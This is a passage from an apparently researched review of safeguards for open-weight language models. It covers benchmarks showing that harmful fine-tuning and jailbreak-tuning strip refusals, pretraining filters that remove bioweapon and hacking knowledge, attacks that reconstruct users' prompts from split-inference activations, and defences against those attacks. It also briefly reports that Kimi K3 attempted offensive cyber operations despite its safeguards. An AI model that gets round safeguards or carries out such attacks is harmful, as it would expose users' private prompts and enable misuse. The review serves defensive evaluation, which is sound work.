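| Noise in activations | 25.7% | 21.1% | 19.9% |

Most of the improvement came from the extra safety training. The refinement's largest gain in the table is just over two percentage points, or about seven requests if the test had 300, as the percentages suggest. On another measure, refinement made the model with noisy weights slightly worse. In Liu and colleagues' one fair comparison, ten refinement steps gave a lower average attack success rate than ten more steps of ordinary training under every kind of disturbance. Refinement adds only 13% to the training time. A developer who expects people to quantize a model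 might reasonably use it, but the gains are too small to replace testing the quantized version.

### Retesting the defences

Researchers have proposed dozens of tampering defences, mostly testing them with attacks and measurements they chose themselves. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that papers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful training. When other teams retested the defences, even the best lasted only several hundred steps.

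TamperBench puts every model through the same tests. Hossain and colleagues ran it on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Five of these were defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with weights published by the defences' developers. Of the nine kinds of tampering, two train the model on harmless data, six train it on harmful data, and one alters its internal vectors while it runs. An automated search tried 40 configurations of each kind of tampering on each model, for about 7,500 trials in total.

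The benchmark then selects the most harmful result in which the tampered model keeps most of its ability. The model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, can fall by at most 10% of its original value, so a model that starts at 45% can't drop below 40.5%. As in the tests of *Addition by Subtraction*, the harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both the number of harmful answers and their quality.

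Every model had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between 0.86 and 0.90. Jailbreak-tuning, a type of harmful fine-tuning, produced the highest score for 14 of the 21 models, but plain harmful fine-tuning was almost as effective, averaging 0.82 against 0.84. Even the harmless data raised the scores, which is consistent with the accidental safety losses seen in local fine-tuning. In smaller experiments with Qwen3-32B and Llama-3-70B-Instruct, tampering produced scores of 0.86 to 0.93, so size doesn't seem to protect a model.

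Ordinary safety training had no consistent effect on how well the models resisted modification. Post-trained Qwen3 models were usually somewhat harder to make harmful than the pretrained versions, but post-trained Llama models were somewhat easier, apparently because they wrote better answers once they complied.

The published defences helped little. One of them, CRL, had a worst-case score of 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the undefended model. TAR's worst-case score was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's, but before any tampering it scored only about 18% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Some of that gap came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers.

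Hossain and colleagues also created another 21 defended models themselves by applying seven defences to each of three models with 8 billion parameters. Two of the defences, CTRL and T-Vaccine, cut the Llama models' MMLU-Pro scores from around 40% to below 10%, yet malicious tampering still produced average harmfulness scores of at least 0.70. Four others left harmfulness within 0.04 of the undefended level on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. One of those four was SDD, which, like SEAM, tries to degrade a model's answers when someone trains it on harmful data. TamperBench did not test SEAM itself.

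Some defences worked against a much weaker attacker who could train only briefly and on very little harmful data. When Hossain and colleagues tuned a defence called Booster for this case, Qwen3-8B's score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, no tuned defence brought the score below 0.82. Such defences may therefore be of some use where a company limits its customers' fine-tuning, but they offer little protection once the weights are public.

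### Why tuning and the loss limit matter

A defence can end up resisting only the fine-tuning settings that its developers tried, as with TAR, which is weak against unfamiliar attacks. If a defence had a 95% chance of surviving each configuration and the outcomes were independent, its chance of surviving 40 would be only about 13%. Real outcomes aren't independent, but an attacker who has downloaded the model can easily keep trying, and results for a few fixed configurations don't measure that risk.

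Without a limit on lost ability, the search for the best attack would tend to find ones that break the model. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, full fine-tuning lowered Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model this damaged may comply with every dangerous request and still lack the ability to help anyone carry one out. The limit matters even more for SEAM, which is meant to leave the attacker with a broken model. Under a 10% limit, only the two gentlest attacks in SEAM's table would count, and the highest harmfulness would be 11.7. That score is low, but it comes from five fixed attacks rather than a search for the best one.

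The limit has weaknesses too. It is relative to each model's own starting point, so if a defence has already ruined the model, an attack can count as a success even though the tampered model has very little knowledge, as happened with TAR. The MMLU-Pro sample also had only 560 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 4 points for a model that scores 45%. That is nearly as large as the 10% loss the benchmark allows, so some of the selected models may have lost more. Sampling error could change individual scores, but it is unlikely to explain why all 21 models failed.

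*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) tested SEAM and TAR and reports that such defences are vulnerable to simple attacks, so beating them may not require an elaborate search.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

The defences in TamperBench try to keep a model refusing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to ensure that the model had little dangerous knowledge to reveal. They removed text related to biological threats before pretraining, using a filter with two stages:

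1. A language model extracted key terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. Any training document with fewer than two of these terms went straight through, which cleared about 92% of the pretraining text.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and discarded those it judged too close to the subject.

The classifier used 0.83% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and discarded every pretraining document that matched the word list, about 8% of the total. Much of that text must have been harmless.

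The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without filtering. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard biology test, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on this version and showed no measurable loss of unrelated knowledge.

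To test resistance to tampering, O'Brien and colleagues trained the models on biology text of the kind they had filtered out. The filtered models still showed substantial resistance after 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as earlier defences had withstood. Training on unrelated, harmless encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid Circuit Breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on dangerous subjects.

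In absolute terms, 10,000 steps is not much. One of these attacks took about 17 hours on two high-end graphics cards, and the paper acknowledges that anyone who can run 100 steps could probably run thousands. It argues that good training data would be the real obstacle, since the dataset and test it used cost more than $200,000 to make. That seems plausible for an amateur, but less so for a well-funded group with its own experts.

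Filtering also fails when someone supplies the missing information in the prompt. The filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when given a passage that contained the answer. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and supplied the passage. A person who can find the right passage may gain little from a model that repeats it, so this failure may matter less than it seems. A model that can combine and explain many such passages would be more worrying, but these small models provide little evidence about that risk.

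O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the model false biology, which they expected to work better than teaching it nothing. This training gave no clear benefit over filtering alone and often increased the filtered models' scores on the biology test.

### Removing knowledge or training refusals

Filtering the training data seems to be the stronger safeguard when a harm depends on specific facts that few documents contain. Safety training leaves most of a model's knowledge in place, so an attacker only has to get the model to use it, whereas after filtering the attacker has to teach the model the subject. Results from TAR also suggest this, because TAR withstood most attacks when used to suppress knowledge but few when used to preserve refusals, although the tests were different.

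Many harms, such as writing abuse, don't require a model to have special knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtering toxic text did not consistently make models harder to tamper with. Two earlier studies they cite found that such filtering sometimes made safety-trained models easier to attack through prompts. They hypothesize that filtering can remove precise knowledge but not a general tendency, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. The results so far fit this hypothesis.

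Filtering also limits the model's knowledge for every user, vaccine researchers as well as terrorists, whereas a refusal can depend on the request. The developer has to choose which subjects to filter before an expensive training run, and can't add the protection to a model that is already public. Refusals cover many more subjects at much lower cost and work against people who won't or can't modify the model, so a developer has good reason to use both methods.

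Filtering is harder for hacking than for biology because hacking draws on the same skills as ordinary programming. Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, released the open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. According to InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), which cites Reuters, the company removed cyberattack material from both the model's training text and the practice environments used for reinforcement learning, and tried to keep general coding ability intact.

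Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the filtering meant to reduce hacking skills solved 90.5%, so the filtering doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19%. But the previous model, Kimi K3, solved only 33.3%, so the new model's other improvements added far more hacking ability than the filtering removed.

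Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of what freely available models can do, which is narrower than making the model safe. The filtering met that aim, since by Moonshot's own count a rival open model from DeepSeek had already scored 85.7%. Refusals had not been a reliable alternative. TechInformed reports that government evaluators found Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. However, the 81% applies to the model as Moonshot trained it. Someone who fine-tuned the weights on the missing material might recover some of the lost skill, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how much.

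## Reconstructing prompts from a split model

Splitting a model between machines doesn't change its weights, so there is little reason to expect it to weaken refusals. The main risk is to privacy. A server that receives only activations can often recover more than 90% of the tokens in a user's prompt if it has the weights of the layers that ran on the user's device.

### How the machines divide the work

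In split inference, the client (the user's device) runs the first few layers and the server runs the rest. If x is the prompt, F_C the client's part of the model and F_S the server's part, then

h = F_C(x)

output = F_S(h)

Here h holds one activation for each token in the prompt, and the output gives the probabilities for the next token. The two machines repeat this for every new token. The server keeps a KV cache for its layers, so after the first round the client sends only the newest token's activation.

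*Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (Cunningham, 2026) describes a working system for Mistral 7B, which has 32 layers. A local graphics card runs the first two layers and the last two, and a rented server runs the 28 in between. Each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 8 kilobytes. The system generates about nine tokens a second over a connection with an 80-millisecond round trip. Because the last layers run locally, the server never receives the answer as text. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) studies a simpler arrangement in which the server runs all the layers after the local ones and picks each new token, so it can read the answer.

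Some systems split the model across a longer chain of computers. In Petals, volunteers pool their graphics cards over the internet, and each card runs a few consecutive layers. Every volunteer in the chain receives activations computed from the user's prompt.

An exact split computes the same function as the whole model F:

F_S(F_C(x)) = F(x)

If a model consisted of the two steps "add 3" and "double", the client would turn 4 into 7 and the server would turn 7 into 14, the same result a single machine would give. A split model should therefore refuse the same requests as the whole one, as long as every machine does its part correctly and the software picks tokens in the same way. A real system can produce different results, for example if it rounds activations to send less data. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language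 Models* that rounding activations to 4 bits badly damaged the text.

None of the split-inference studies cited here measured refusals. Cunningham checked that the output stayed identical token for token, but that test compared two ways of generating text within the split system, not the split model with the whole one.

### Prompts and training data

Researchers sometimes call prompt inversion "model inversion", but in its older sense that term means using a model's outputs to reconstruct its training data. *Model Inversion in Split Learning for Personalized LLMs* (Shu, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the older sense to work by Fredrikson and colleagues on simple regression models. Prompt inversion instead recovers what someone has just typed, so it can expose people whose data was never in the training set, and removing private records from that set does not prevent it.

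Shu and colleagues use the older name for an attack on prompts. They trained a second language model to reconstruct text from its activations, and report scores of 38% to 75% across scenarios. From activations after the 20th layer, the second model reproduced one sentence word for word but turned "deep sea or fresh water?" into "water borne or deep sea?" That is accurate enough to reveal the topic of a conversation, but not to reliably recover an account number.

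### Why activations reveal text

An activation has far more capacity than it needs to identify a token. The 4,096 16-bit numbers in Cunningham's system hold 65,536 bits, while identifying one token from a vocabulary of 150,000 takes about 17 bits. Whether an activation reveals the token depends on what the model stores in it, since a vector of 4,096 zeros takes up the same space and reveals nothing.

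Much of the information in the activation at each position is about the token itself. Each layer adds its result to the activation it received, so traces of the original word can survive many layers. Luo, Yu and Xiao (2025), in *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks*, compared the prompt "Look at the dog sitting on the floor" with the same prompt with "dog" replaced by "cat". After the first layer of GPT-2 and of Llama-3.2, the activations differed a great deal at the changed word but only slightly at later words, even though attention had mixed some information about the animal into them.

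As a result, activations for the same token form a cluster, whatever came before it. An attacker who knows where the clusters are can decode the tokens almost like a substitution cipher. In later layers the clusters spread out and overlap, which makes this harder. Overlap in a two-dimensional plot can be misleading, though, because the clusters may still be separate in the thousands of dimensions of the activations themselves.

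### Distinct prompts, distinct activations

Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that two different prompts produce different activations with probability one. This holds even for the activation of the last token alone, which depends on the whole prompt.

To see how the proof works, take two prompts s and s′, and let r(s; θ) be the last token's activation when the model has weights θ. The squared distance between the two activations is

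D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖²

The prompts collide if D is zero. Nikolaou and colleagues assume that every part of the model is real-analytic, a strong form of smoothness, which makes D real-analytic too. D is therefore either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume. They rule out the first case by constructing weights that separate the prompts. Randomly chosen weights have no chance of landing in a set with no volume, just as a random point in a square has no chance of landing exactly on a given line.

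The proof rules out training moving the weights into the colliding set. It shows that a step of gradient descent can stretch and bend the space of possible weights but can't flatten a region with volume into a set with zero volume.

The theorem assumes a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. The initial weights must be drawn at random from a continuous distribution, and training must consist of finitely many gradient steps of limited size. Someone could still deliberately build a model with collisions, for instance by giving two tokens the same starting vector. The proof also doesn't cover quantization, because rounding isn't smooth. Strictly speaking, it doesn't cover any calculation on a real computer, which rounds every number it stores.

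Nikolaou and colleagues compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, and found no collisions in any model or layer they tested. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer and 0.62 apart after the last, against a collision threshold of 0.000001. They also took the ten prompts with the closest activations, added every possible next token to each, and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions. They found none in versions of several models with 4-bit and 8-bit weights either.

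Although only one prompt fits, an attacker still has to find it, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about 10⁹⁴ possible prompts of 20 tokens. The same paper introduces an algorithm, SipIt, that avoids this search by using the activations at every position, which a server in split inference receives. The first activation depends only on the first token, so the attacker can identify that token by trying each one in the vocabulary. The second activation depends on the first two tokens. The attacker already knows the first, so they can find the second in the same way, and so on. This takes at most 20 × 50,000, or one million, guesses.

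SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, taking an average of 28 seconds for 20 tokens. It also recovered every token of 50 shorter prompts from 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It still works when the activations contain small errors, provided each error is less than half the distance between the closest candidates.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, examined the errors made by a less exact search, using the last layer of GPT-2 and ten-token prompts. On text from web pages, they recovered between 35% and 97.5% of the prompts perfectly, depending on how extensively they searched. On Wikipedia text, the lightest search recovered only 10%. Most errors were in common function words, while words that carry meaning were recovered almost perfectly. The attacker can also detect a mistake without seeing the original,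 because the wrong token produces activations that don't match. The prompts were short and the model is small and old, but the pattern is bad for privacy because a prompt with errors only in its function words still reveals most of its meaning.

### When the server knows the weights

Fan and Wang tested a passive server, which does its share of the computation correctly while also trying to recover the prompt. They assumed the server has access to all the model's weights, including those on the client. This is realistic because the server's owner often built the model or downloaded it from a public site. Such an attack leaves no trace the user could notice.

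The ActInv attack searches for the input whose activations most closely match those the server received. The server runs the client's layers on a guess and compares the results, since it can't simply run the layers backwards. Tokens are discrete, with nothing halfway between "dog" and "cat", so ActInv searches among continuous vectors, which it can adjust gradually, and replaces each with the nearest token at the end. It works on the whole prompt at once, whereas SipIt goes one token at a time.

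The tests covered ten models from the Qwen3 and Falcon families, with 0.6 to 30 billion parameters. The client ran the first five layers. The prompts came from two datasets, one of general questions and one of patients' questions to doctors. ActInv recovered between 92.1% and 99.9% of the original tokens. The medical questions averaged 112 tokens, so at the lowest rate ActInv would miss about nine tokens per question, and it would typically miss fewer than one. Using a bigger model offered no protection. The smallest Falcon model leaked the least, about 92% of tokens, while the largest leaked about 99%.

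These percentages probably don't measure whether each token is in the right position. The reconstruction has as many tokens as the original, so a position-by-position score would give equal precision and recall, but the paper reports different values. A separate measure that accounts for order ranged from 0.90 to 0.99 out of 1, so most of the text was evidently in the right order too.

The injectivity theorem does not guarantee that ActInv recovers prompts exactly, although Fan and Wang argue that it does. Under the theorem, no two sequences of real tokens share the same activations, but ActInv searches among vectors that mostly don't correspond to any token. Qu and colleagues found many such inputs that produced nearly the right activations but turned into meaningless text. ActInv's high scores are experimental results and could be lower for a different model or a deeper cut.

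In a direct comparison on Qwen3-8B, ActInv scored 99.5% on an average of precision and recall, and the attack by Qu and colleagues scored 98.5%. ActInv took about seven minutes per prompt on one gaming graphics card, and the other attack took nearly ten. In a separate test, ActInv and SipIt both scored about 99.7%, and ActInv was six times faster. However, Fan and Wang cut the prompts in that test to a tenth of their length, which left only about four tokens on average. All the strong attacks work well when the server knows the weights and the client runs only a few layers.

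### Moving the cut deeper

A client could run more layers itself, so that the activations go through more processing before anyone else sees them. Qu and colleagues tested this on Llama-65B, which has 80 layers, using airline reviews as prompts. They placed the attacker at each position after the client in a chain of five machines.

| Layers before the attacker | Tokens recovered | Key names and terms recovered in full |
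|---|---|---|
| 16 | 93.2% | 77.3% |
| 32 | 91.0% | 69.5% |
| 48 | 89.9% | 67.5% |
| 64 | 87.5% | 65.5% |

The attacker's recovery rate fell by less than six percentage points between 16 layers and 64. In a chain of four machines, the last one recovered 88.4% of tokens after 60 layers, while the best earlier method that Qu and colleagues tried recovered 22.8%. The attacker recovered fewer names in full because a name often takes several tokens and all of them must be right, though someone reading the result could often guess the rest. If each token has an 87.5% chance of being recovered, a three-token name is recovered in full about 67% of the time.

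Depth made more difference in Fan and Wang's tests on the smallest Qwen3 model, where the client also set half of the activation values to zero. Recovery of general questions fell from 98.9% of tokens with two client layers to 69.8% with seven. These figures don't show the effect of depth alone, because zeroing the values also reduced recovery. With five client layers, ActInv recovered 85.5% of tokens with zeroing and 98.5% without it.

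The search method probably matters too. Qu and colleagues recovered only 38.5% of tokens with a simple search on activations from 60 layers, but 88.4% when they kept the search close to real tokens and checked candidates against the activations. ActInv is closer to the simple search, and Fan and Wang's depth test stopped at seven layers, so ActInv may not work as well near the end of a model as it does near the start.

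Splitting the model at a later layer is a poor tradeoff for the user. Running 64 of 80 layers locally removes most of the reason for using a server, and an attacker who knows the weights could still read most of the prompt.

### When the attacker doesn't know the weights

An attacker without the client's weights can't test guesses on its own copy of the client's layers. Cunningham relies on this, assuming that the server has no access to those layers. In this setup, an attacker recovered about 59% of tokens when the client ran two layers before the server and about 35% when it ran eight. A better attack might recover more.

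The assumption fails for an unmodified public model, as Cunningham acknowledges, because the server's owner can download the same weights. The proposed answer is to customise the local layers, for example with a LoRA adapter. Results from Qu and colleagues suggest that keeping the adapter private isn't enough. Their attacker had the public base model but not the client's adapter, and estimated the adapter and the prompt together. It recovered 85.4% of tokens from a 65-billion-parameter model and about 90% from two 30-billion-parameter models. An adapter usually changes a model only slightly, so the public weights still closely approximate the private ones.

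Luo and colleagues considered an attacker who doesn't know any of the client's weights but can send text through the client's layers and see the activations. This is plausible in a volunteer network like Petals, where the same person can both use the model and host some of its layers. The attacker collects examples of tokens and their activations, then trains a classifier to recognise the clusters that the activations form.

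With unlimited queries and training text similar to the target prompts, the classifier recovered more than 90% of tokens at every layer tested. It was less reliable when the training text was dissimilar. After training on Wikipedia, it recovered 98% of Wikipedia tokens from a late layer of GPT-2 but only 61% of tokens from a set of questions, because it had never seen about a quarter of those tokens. Luo and colleagues fixed much of this by generating extra examples of the missing tokens, which took roughly 30 times as many queries.

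The table shows how that improved attack, trained on Wikipedia, performed on prompts containing personal details such as names and dates. The last column gives results for an existing attack that uses only the model's written answer.

| Model | After layer 1 | Near the middle | After the last layer | From the answer alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5 | 97.4% | 84.4% | 80.7% | 39.0% |
| Llama-3.2 | 92.1% | 89.5% | 81.1% | 29.9% |
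| GPT-2 | 92.6% | 91.4% | 83.9% | 20.6% |

Even after the last layer, the attacker recovered more than 80% of the tokens without knowing any of the client's weights. These models have 0.8 to 3.8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones.

Limiting the attacker's queries helps more. When the attacker could send only about as many tokens as the vocabulary contains, it recovered more than 50% of the prompt's tokens from early layers but few from late ones. Luo and colleagues judge that 40% is enough to reveal a prompt's key ideas, so the early-layer recovery is still a serious leak. Cunningham's 35% is just below that threshold.

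Fan and Wang recovered about 43% of tokens after five layers when they tried the classifier attack on Qwen3-8B, whereas Luo and colleagues had reported over 90% with well-matched training data. The difference may come from the training data or from how each team set up the attack. Either way, the classifier seems to depend more on good preparation than the attacks that use known weights, which need no training examples.

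In these studies, prompts are safest when the client's early layers are private and substantially different from any public model, and outsiders can't query the client. This setup is unusual, since a company would have to train those layers and keep them secret, and most people who split a model do so because they lack computing power. Others may prefer to add noise to the activations or use another form of protection.

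### Guessing the prompt from the answer

A model's written answer can also reveal something about the prompt, but much less than its activations do. Many prompts can lead to the same answer. For example, "What is 2 + 2?" and "What is 1 + 3?" should both produce "4", even though their activations differ. The injectivity theorem doesn't apply to the answer, because choosing a single token discards most of the information in the activation that produced it.

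*An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion* (Ye, Hu and colleagues, 2025) includes the last machine in a split chain among the possible attackers, since it may see the model's answer. Across eight sets of user prompts, the existing methods tested reproduced the exact prompt at most 4.3% of the time. But the reconstructions were often close in meaning, so an answer about a drug's side effects can still reveal that someone asked about them. The paper's new method improved the overlap in wording by an average of about 5 points out of 100.

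These attacks differ in the access they need. *PTP* (Suhail, Naidu and colleagues, 2026) lists one earlier method that requires the model's full next-token probabilities and another that needs about 64 answers to the same hidden prompt. The paper's own method needs only one answer and no weights or probabilities. It trains a model to write backwards, predicting each token from the ones that follow it. But any prompt that would produce a similar answer counts as a solution, so the method can succeed without finding the user's own words.

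Cunningham's system closes this route by keeping the final layers on the user's device. But the server receives an activation for every token of the answer the model generates, so a server that can reconstruct the prompt from activations could try to recover the answer in the same way.

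## Protecting activations and checking remote computation

When a user runs part of a model on someone else's server, the operator can try to read the prompt or send back wrong results. Privacy defences that need little computation leave much of the prompt readable or make the answers worse, while the methods that hide it properly are slow or require trust in special hardware. Checks on the server's work are less developed, and the best-documented one protects training rather than everyday use.

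### Random noise and dropped activations

The simplest defence adds a random number to each activation value before sending it. Another, called sparsification, sets the smallest values to zero. Fan and Wang tested both against ActInv, an attack they designed for a server that knows the client's weights, and compared them with their own defence, PriPert. The table shows the share of tokens that ActInv recovered from general questions to Qwen3-0.6B, followed by GPT-4o's grades for the quality of the model's answers, from 0 to 4. The noise level rises tenfold with each step, from 0.0001 to 1. The other two defences set 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% of the values to zero.

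| Strength | Random noise | Smallest values dropped | PriPert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98.5%, 3.16 | 98.4%, 3.13 | 79.7%, 3.22 |
| 2 | 98.5%, 3.14 | 97.4%, 2.77 | 50.7%, 3.11 |
| 3 | 98.3%, 3.07 | 85.5%, 2.36 | 30.7%, 2.92 |
| 4 | 86.8%, 2.64 | 61.1%, 1.84 | 14.5%, 2.63 |
| 5 | 2.9%, 0.54 | 22.6%, 1.62 | 2.4%, 2.34 |

Random noise hid almost nothing until it was strong enough to damage the answers, and the strongest noise ruined them. No noise levels between 0.1 and 1 were tested, so one in that range might offer a better compromise for this model. A better compromise seems unlikely for Falcon3-1B, where the strongest noise cut answer quality to 0.53 and the attacker still recovered 68% of the tokens.

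Dropping small values was not much better. With 70% of them gone, the attacker recovered 61% of the tokens from the small Qwen model and 76% from the 30-billion-parameter version. Both defences add almost no computing time. Fan and Wang didn't tune ActInv to the noise, so an attacker who did might recover more.

### Why some layers leak more than others

Noise should protect a prompt better when it is added after layers that shrink their inputs. If a layer multiplies its input by 0.1 and noise changes the output by 0.01, a server reconstructing the input from the output will be off by 0.1. If the layer multiplies by 10, the same noise causes an error of only 0.001. Real layers shrink some directions and stretch others, so the direction of the noise matters as well as its size.

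Fan and Wang try to capture this with the Perturbation Amplification Factor (PAF):

PAF = average of Σᵢ | ‖J‖ · cos θᵢ / √(σᵢ + 1) |

J is a table of how much each output changes when each input changes, and ‖J‖ is its overall size. σᵢ is the square of how strongly the layer stretches direction i, and θᵢ is the angle between that direction and the noise after multiplication by J. The average is over random noise. A high PAF is supposed to mean the layer resists reconstruction.

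The measured values varied widely, ranging from 0.116 to 5.281 in Falcon3-1B. The first normalisation layer, which rescales its input to a standard size, scored 7.501 in Qwen3-0.6B but only 0.328 in Falcon3-1B. Activation functions, the simple nonlinear steps inside each layer, scored low in all four models tested, and Fan and Wang call them weak links. When they removed these steps, the model produced only meaningless characters.

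The formula doesn't match the idea behind it. It gives about 0.1 for the layer that multiplies by 0.1 and about 1 for the layer that multiplies by 10, although the first amplifies errors a hundred times more than the second. Fan and Wang also tested PAF by bypassing one layer at a time. They expected the attack to improve most when the bypassed layer had a high PAF, which would produce a positive correlation between PAF and the attack's success, but the correlations they report are negative in all four models, from −0.59 to −0.81. Leakage probably differs between layers, but PAF is not a reliable guide to which ones leak most.

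### Aiming the disturbance

PriPert doesn't depend on PAF being right. It looks for the change δ to the activations that causes the largest error Δ in the reconstructed prompt:

maximise ‖Δ‖, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ μ

The limit μ keeps the change to the activations small enough for the model to still answer properly. PriPert uses gradients from the client's own layers to estimate how changes to the activations affect the reconstruction, so it doesn't need access to the server's part of the model. Fan and Wang got better results by zeroing selected values than by adding a small amount of targeted noise.

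In Fan and Wang's tests, PriPert beat the simpler defences. At strength 4 in the table, it gave the same answer quality as random noise, but the attacker recovered 15% of the tokens instead of 87%. Fan and Wang recommend setting about half the values to zero. At that setting, the answers stayed fluent but were less complete, with an average completeness score of 1.48, compared with 2.20 at the weakest setting. Results were worse for Falcon3-1B, where the same setting left 46% of tokens readable and cut answer quality to 1.19. Patients' questions to doctors were also harder to hide than general questions, perhaps because medical terms are more distinctive.

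The client needed 4.4 seconds per 1,000 tokens on a gaming graphics card, compared with about one second for the simpler defences. Protecting only sensitive words, about 4% of the medical text, cut this to 1.2 seconds. But Fan and Wang don't report how much of the prompt this version hides, and they used GPT-5 to find the sensitive words. A user would need a program that finds them locally, because sending the prompt to another company's server would expose the words the defence is meant to hide.

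They also tested three earlier attacks on Qwen3-8B with half the values set to zero. The strongest, by Qu and colleagues, recovered 46% of the tokens, down from 96% with ordinary sparsification. Luo and colleagues consider 40% enough to reveal a prompt's key ideas.

None of these attackers fully adapted to PriPert. An obvious adaptation is to ignore the zeros. ActInv doesn't quite do this, although Fan and Wang argue that it does because it compares activations by the angle between them. If the real activation is (3, 4) and the client sends (0, 4), the correct guess has a cosine similarity of 0.8 to what the server received, while the wrong guess (0, 4) scores 1. The zeros can therefore still mislead ActInv, and PriPert may look stronger than it would against a fully adaptive attacker.

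The evidence for PriPert is experimental. The paper also claims to prove that a large enough μ makes the true token unrecoverable by any attack, but the proof relies on an assumption that does not always hold. It assumes that an error large enough to make another token the closest match must point towards one. If the true token is at 0 and the nearest alternative is at 1, an error of 0.6 in the other direction leaves the true token closest.

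Even a perfect version would not fully protect the prompt in this setup, because the server picks the output tokens and can read the answer, which may reveal what the user asked. In one example, a user asked why some people enjoy being scared. With 90% of the values set to zero, ActInv recovered only gibberish, but the model's answer still mentioned horror movies and roller coasters.

### Keeping the first and last layers local

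Cunningham's system closes that gap by running the last layers as well as the first on the user's graphics card, so the server receives only activations. This doesn't reduce answer quality, because the layers perform the same calculations wherever they run.

Splitting the model slows it down. The local card could run all of Mistral 7B at about 39 tokens a second, but the split system ran at about 8 without shortcuts, mostly because of network delays. Splitting makes more sense for a model that doesn't fit on the card. A split 12-billion-parameter model ran at about the same speed as the split 7B and used only 4.9 gigabytes of local memory. Each extra local layer adds about 3 milliseconds to a step that takes about 120 milliseconds.

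Keeping the last layers local matters even more in fine-tuning, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning*. To measure the model's error, the machine that runs the last layers needs the correct next token at every position. Those tokens are the training text shifted by one place, so a server running the last layers would receive the private text directly. Moving these layers to the client doubles the traffic in each training step.

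In Cunningham's experiment, the attacker who recovered about 59% of tokens did so without the vocabulary tables, which convert tokens to vectors at the start and vectors back to tokens at the end. The attacker learned from about 880 examples of activations and their tokens. This contradicts Cunningham's argument that the server can't tell which tokens the activations represent because it lacks those tables. He calls the 59% a lower bound, since the attacker treated each token separately and had little training data.

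The claim is even weaker for a public model, because anyone can download its tables. Keeping an adapter private did little to stop Qu and colleagues' attack. Cunningham suggests randomly changing the split point for each request, but didn't test this against an attacker.

An even shallower split offers less protection. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a system in *Efficient and Privacy Aware Edge Cloud Collaborative Inference for Large Language Models*. The client looks up the vectors for the prompt and sends them to a server that runs all the main layers. If the vocabulary table is public, the server could match many of those vectors to tokens, unless the client's private components change them substantially. The client also sends each output token to the server for checking, so the answer isn't private either. Li and colleagues list what the server can see and say that the system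 has no formal privacy guarantee, but they didn't test it with a reconstruction attack.

### Differential privacy and trained defences

Differential privacy adds noise in a way that limits how much an observer can learn. In its basic form, it requires that for any two prompts x and x′, and any message the server might receive,

P(message | x) ≤ e^ε · P(message | x′)

With ε = 0.1, every message is nearly as likely under one prompt as under the other, so the server learns very little about which prompt the user typed. A larger ε allows less noise and more leakage.

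In *VFLAIR-LLM*, Gu, Fan and colleagues (2025) compared nine defences, including one based on differential privacy with ε between 50 and 500. Even at ε = 50, the formula allows a message to be about 5 × 10²¹ times as likely under one prompt as under another. A bound that loose guarantees no useful privacy, so any protection this defence gave in the tests came from the practical effect of the noise.

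Differential privacy worked better than sparsification but worse than MID, the best method, which trains an extra module to pass on as little information about the input as possible while still letting the model do its job. Gu and colleagues scored each defence on a scale where 1 means full accuracy and no reconstruction of the input. When they trained BERT, a small older model, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, the best scores were 0.93 for MID, 0.86 for differential privacy and 0.69 for sparsification. When they instead added noise to a finished model, accuracy dropped sharply as the protection increased. Running five layers locally instead of two improved the results, mainly for noise and sparsification.

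MID looks promising, but a determined attacker would probably be harder to stop than the attacks in these tests. Two of the three reconstruction attacks recovered much less text on harder tasks, such as maths, even with no defence. The third prepares for noisy activations, which makes it partly adaptive to differential privacy, but none of the three was designed specifically to beat MID.

### Encryption and protected hardware

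Ordinary encryption protects activations from anyone listening on the network, but the server has to decrypt them before using them. In Li and colleagues' tests of a model running entirely in the cloud, encrypting the traffic added only about 5% to the time per token.

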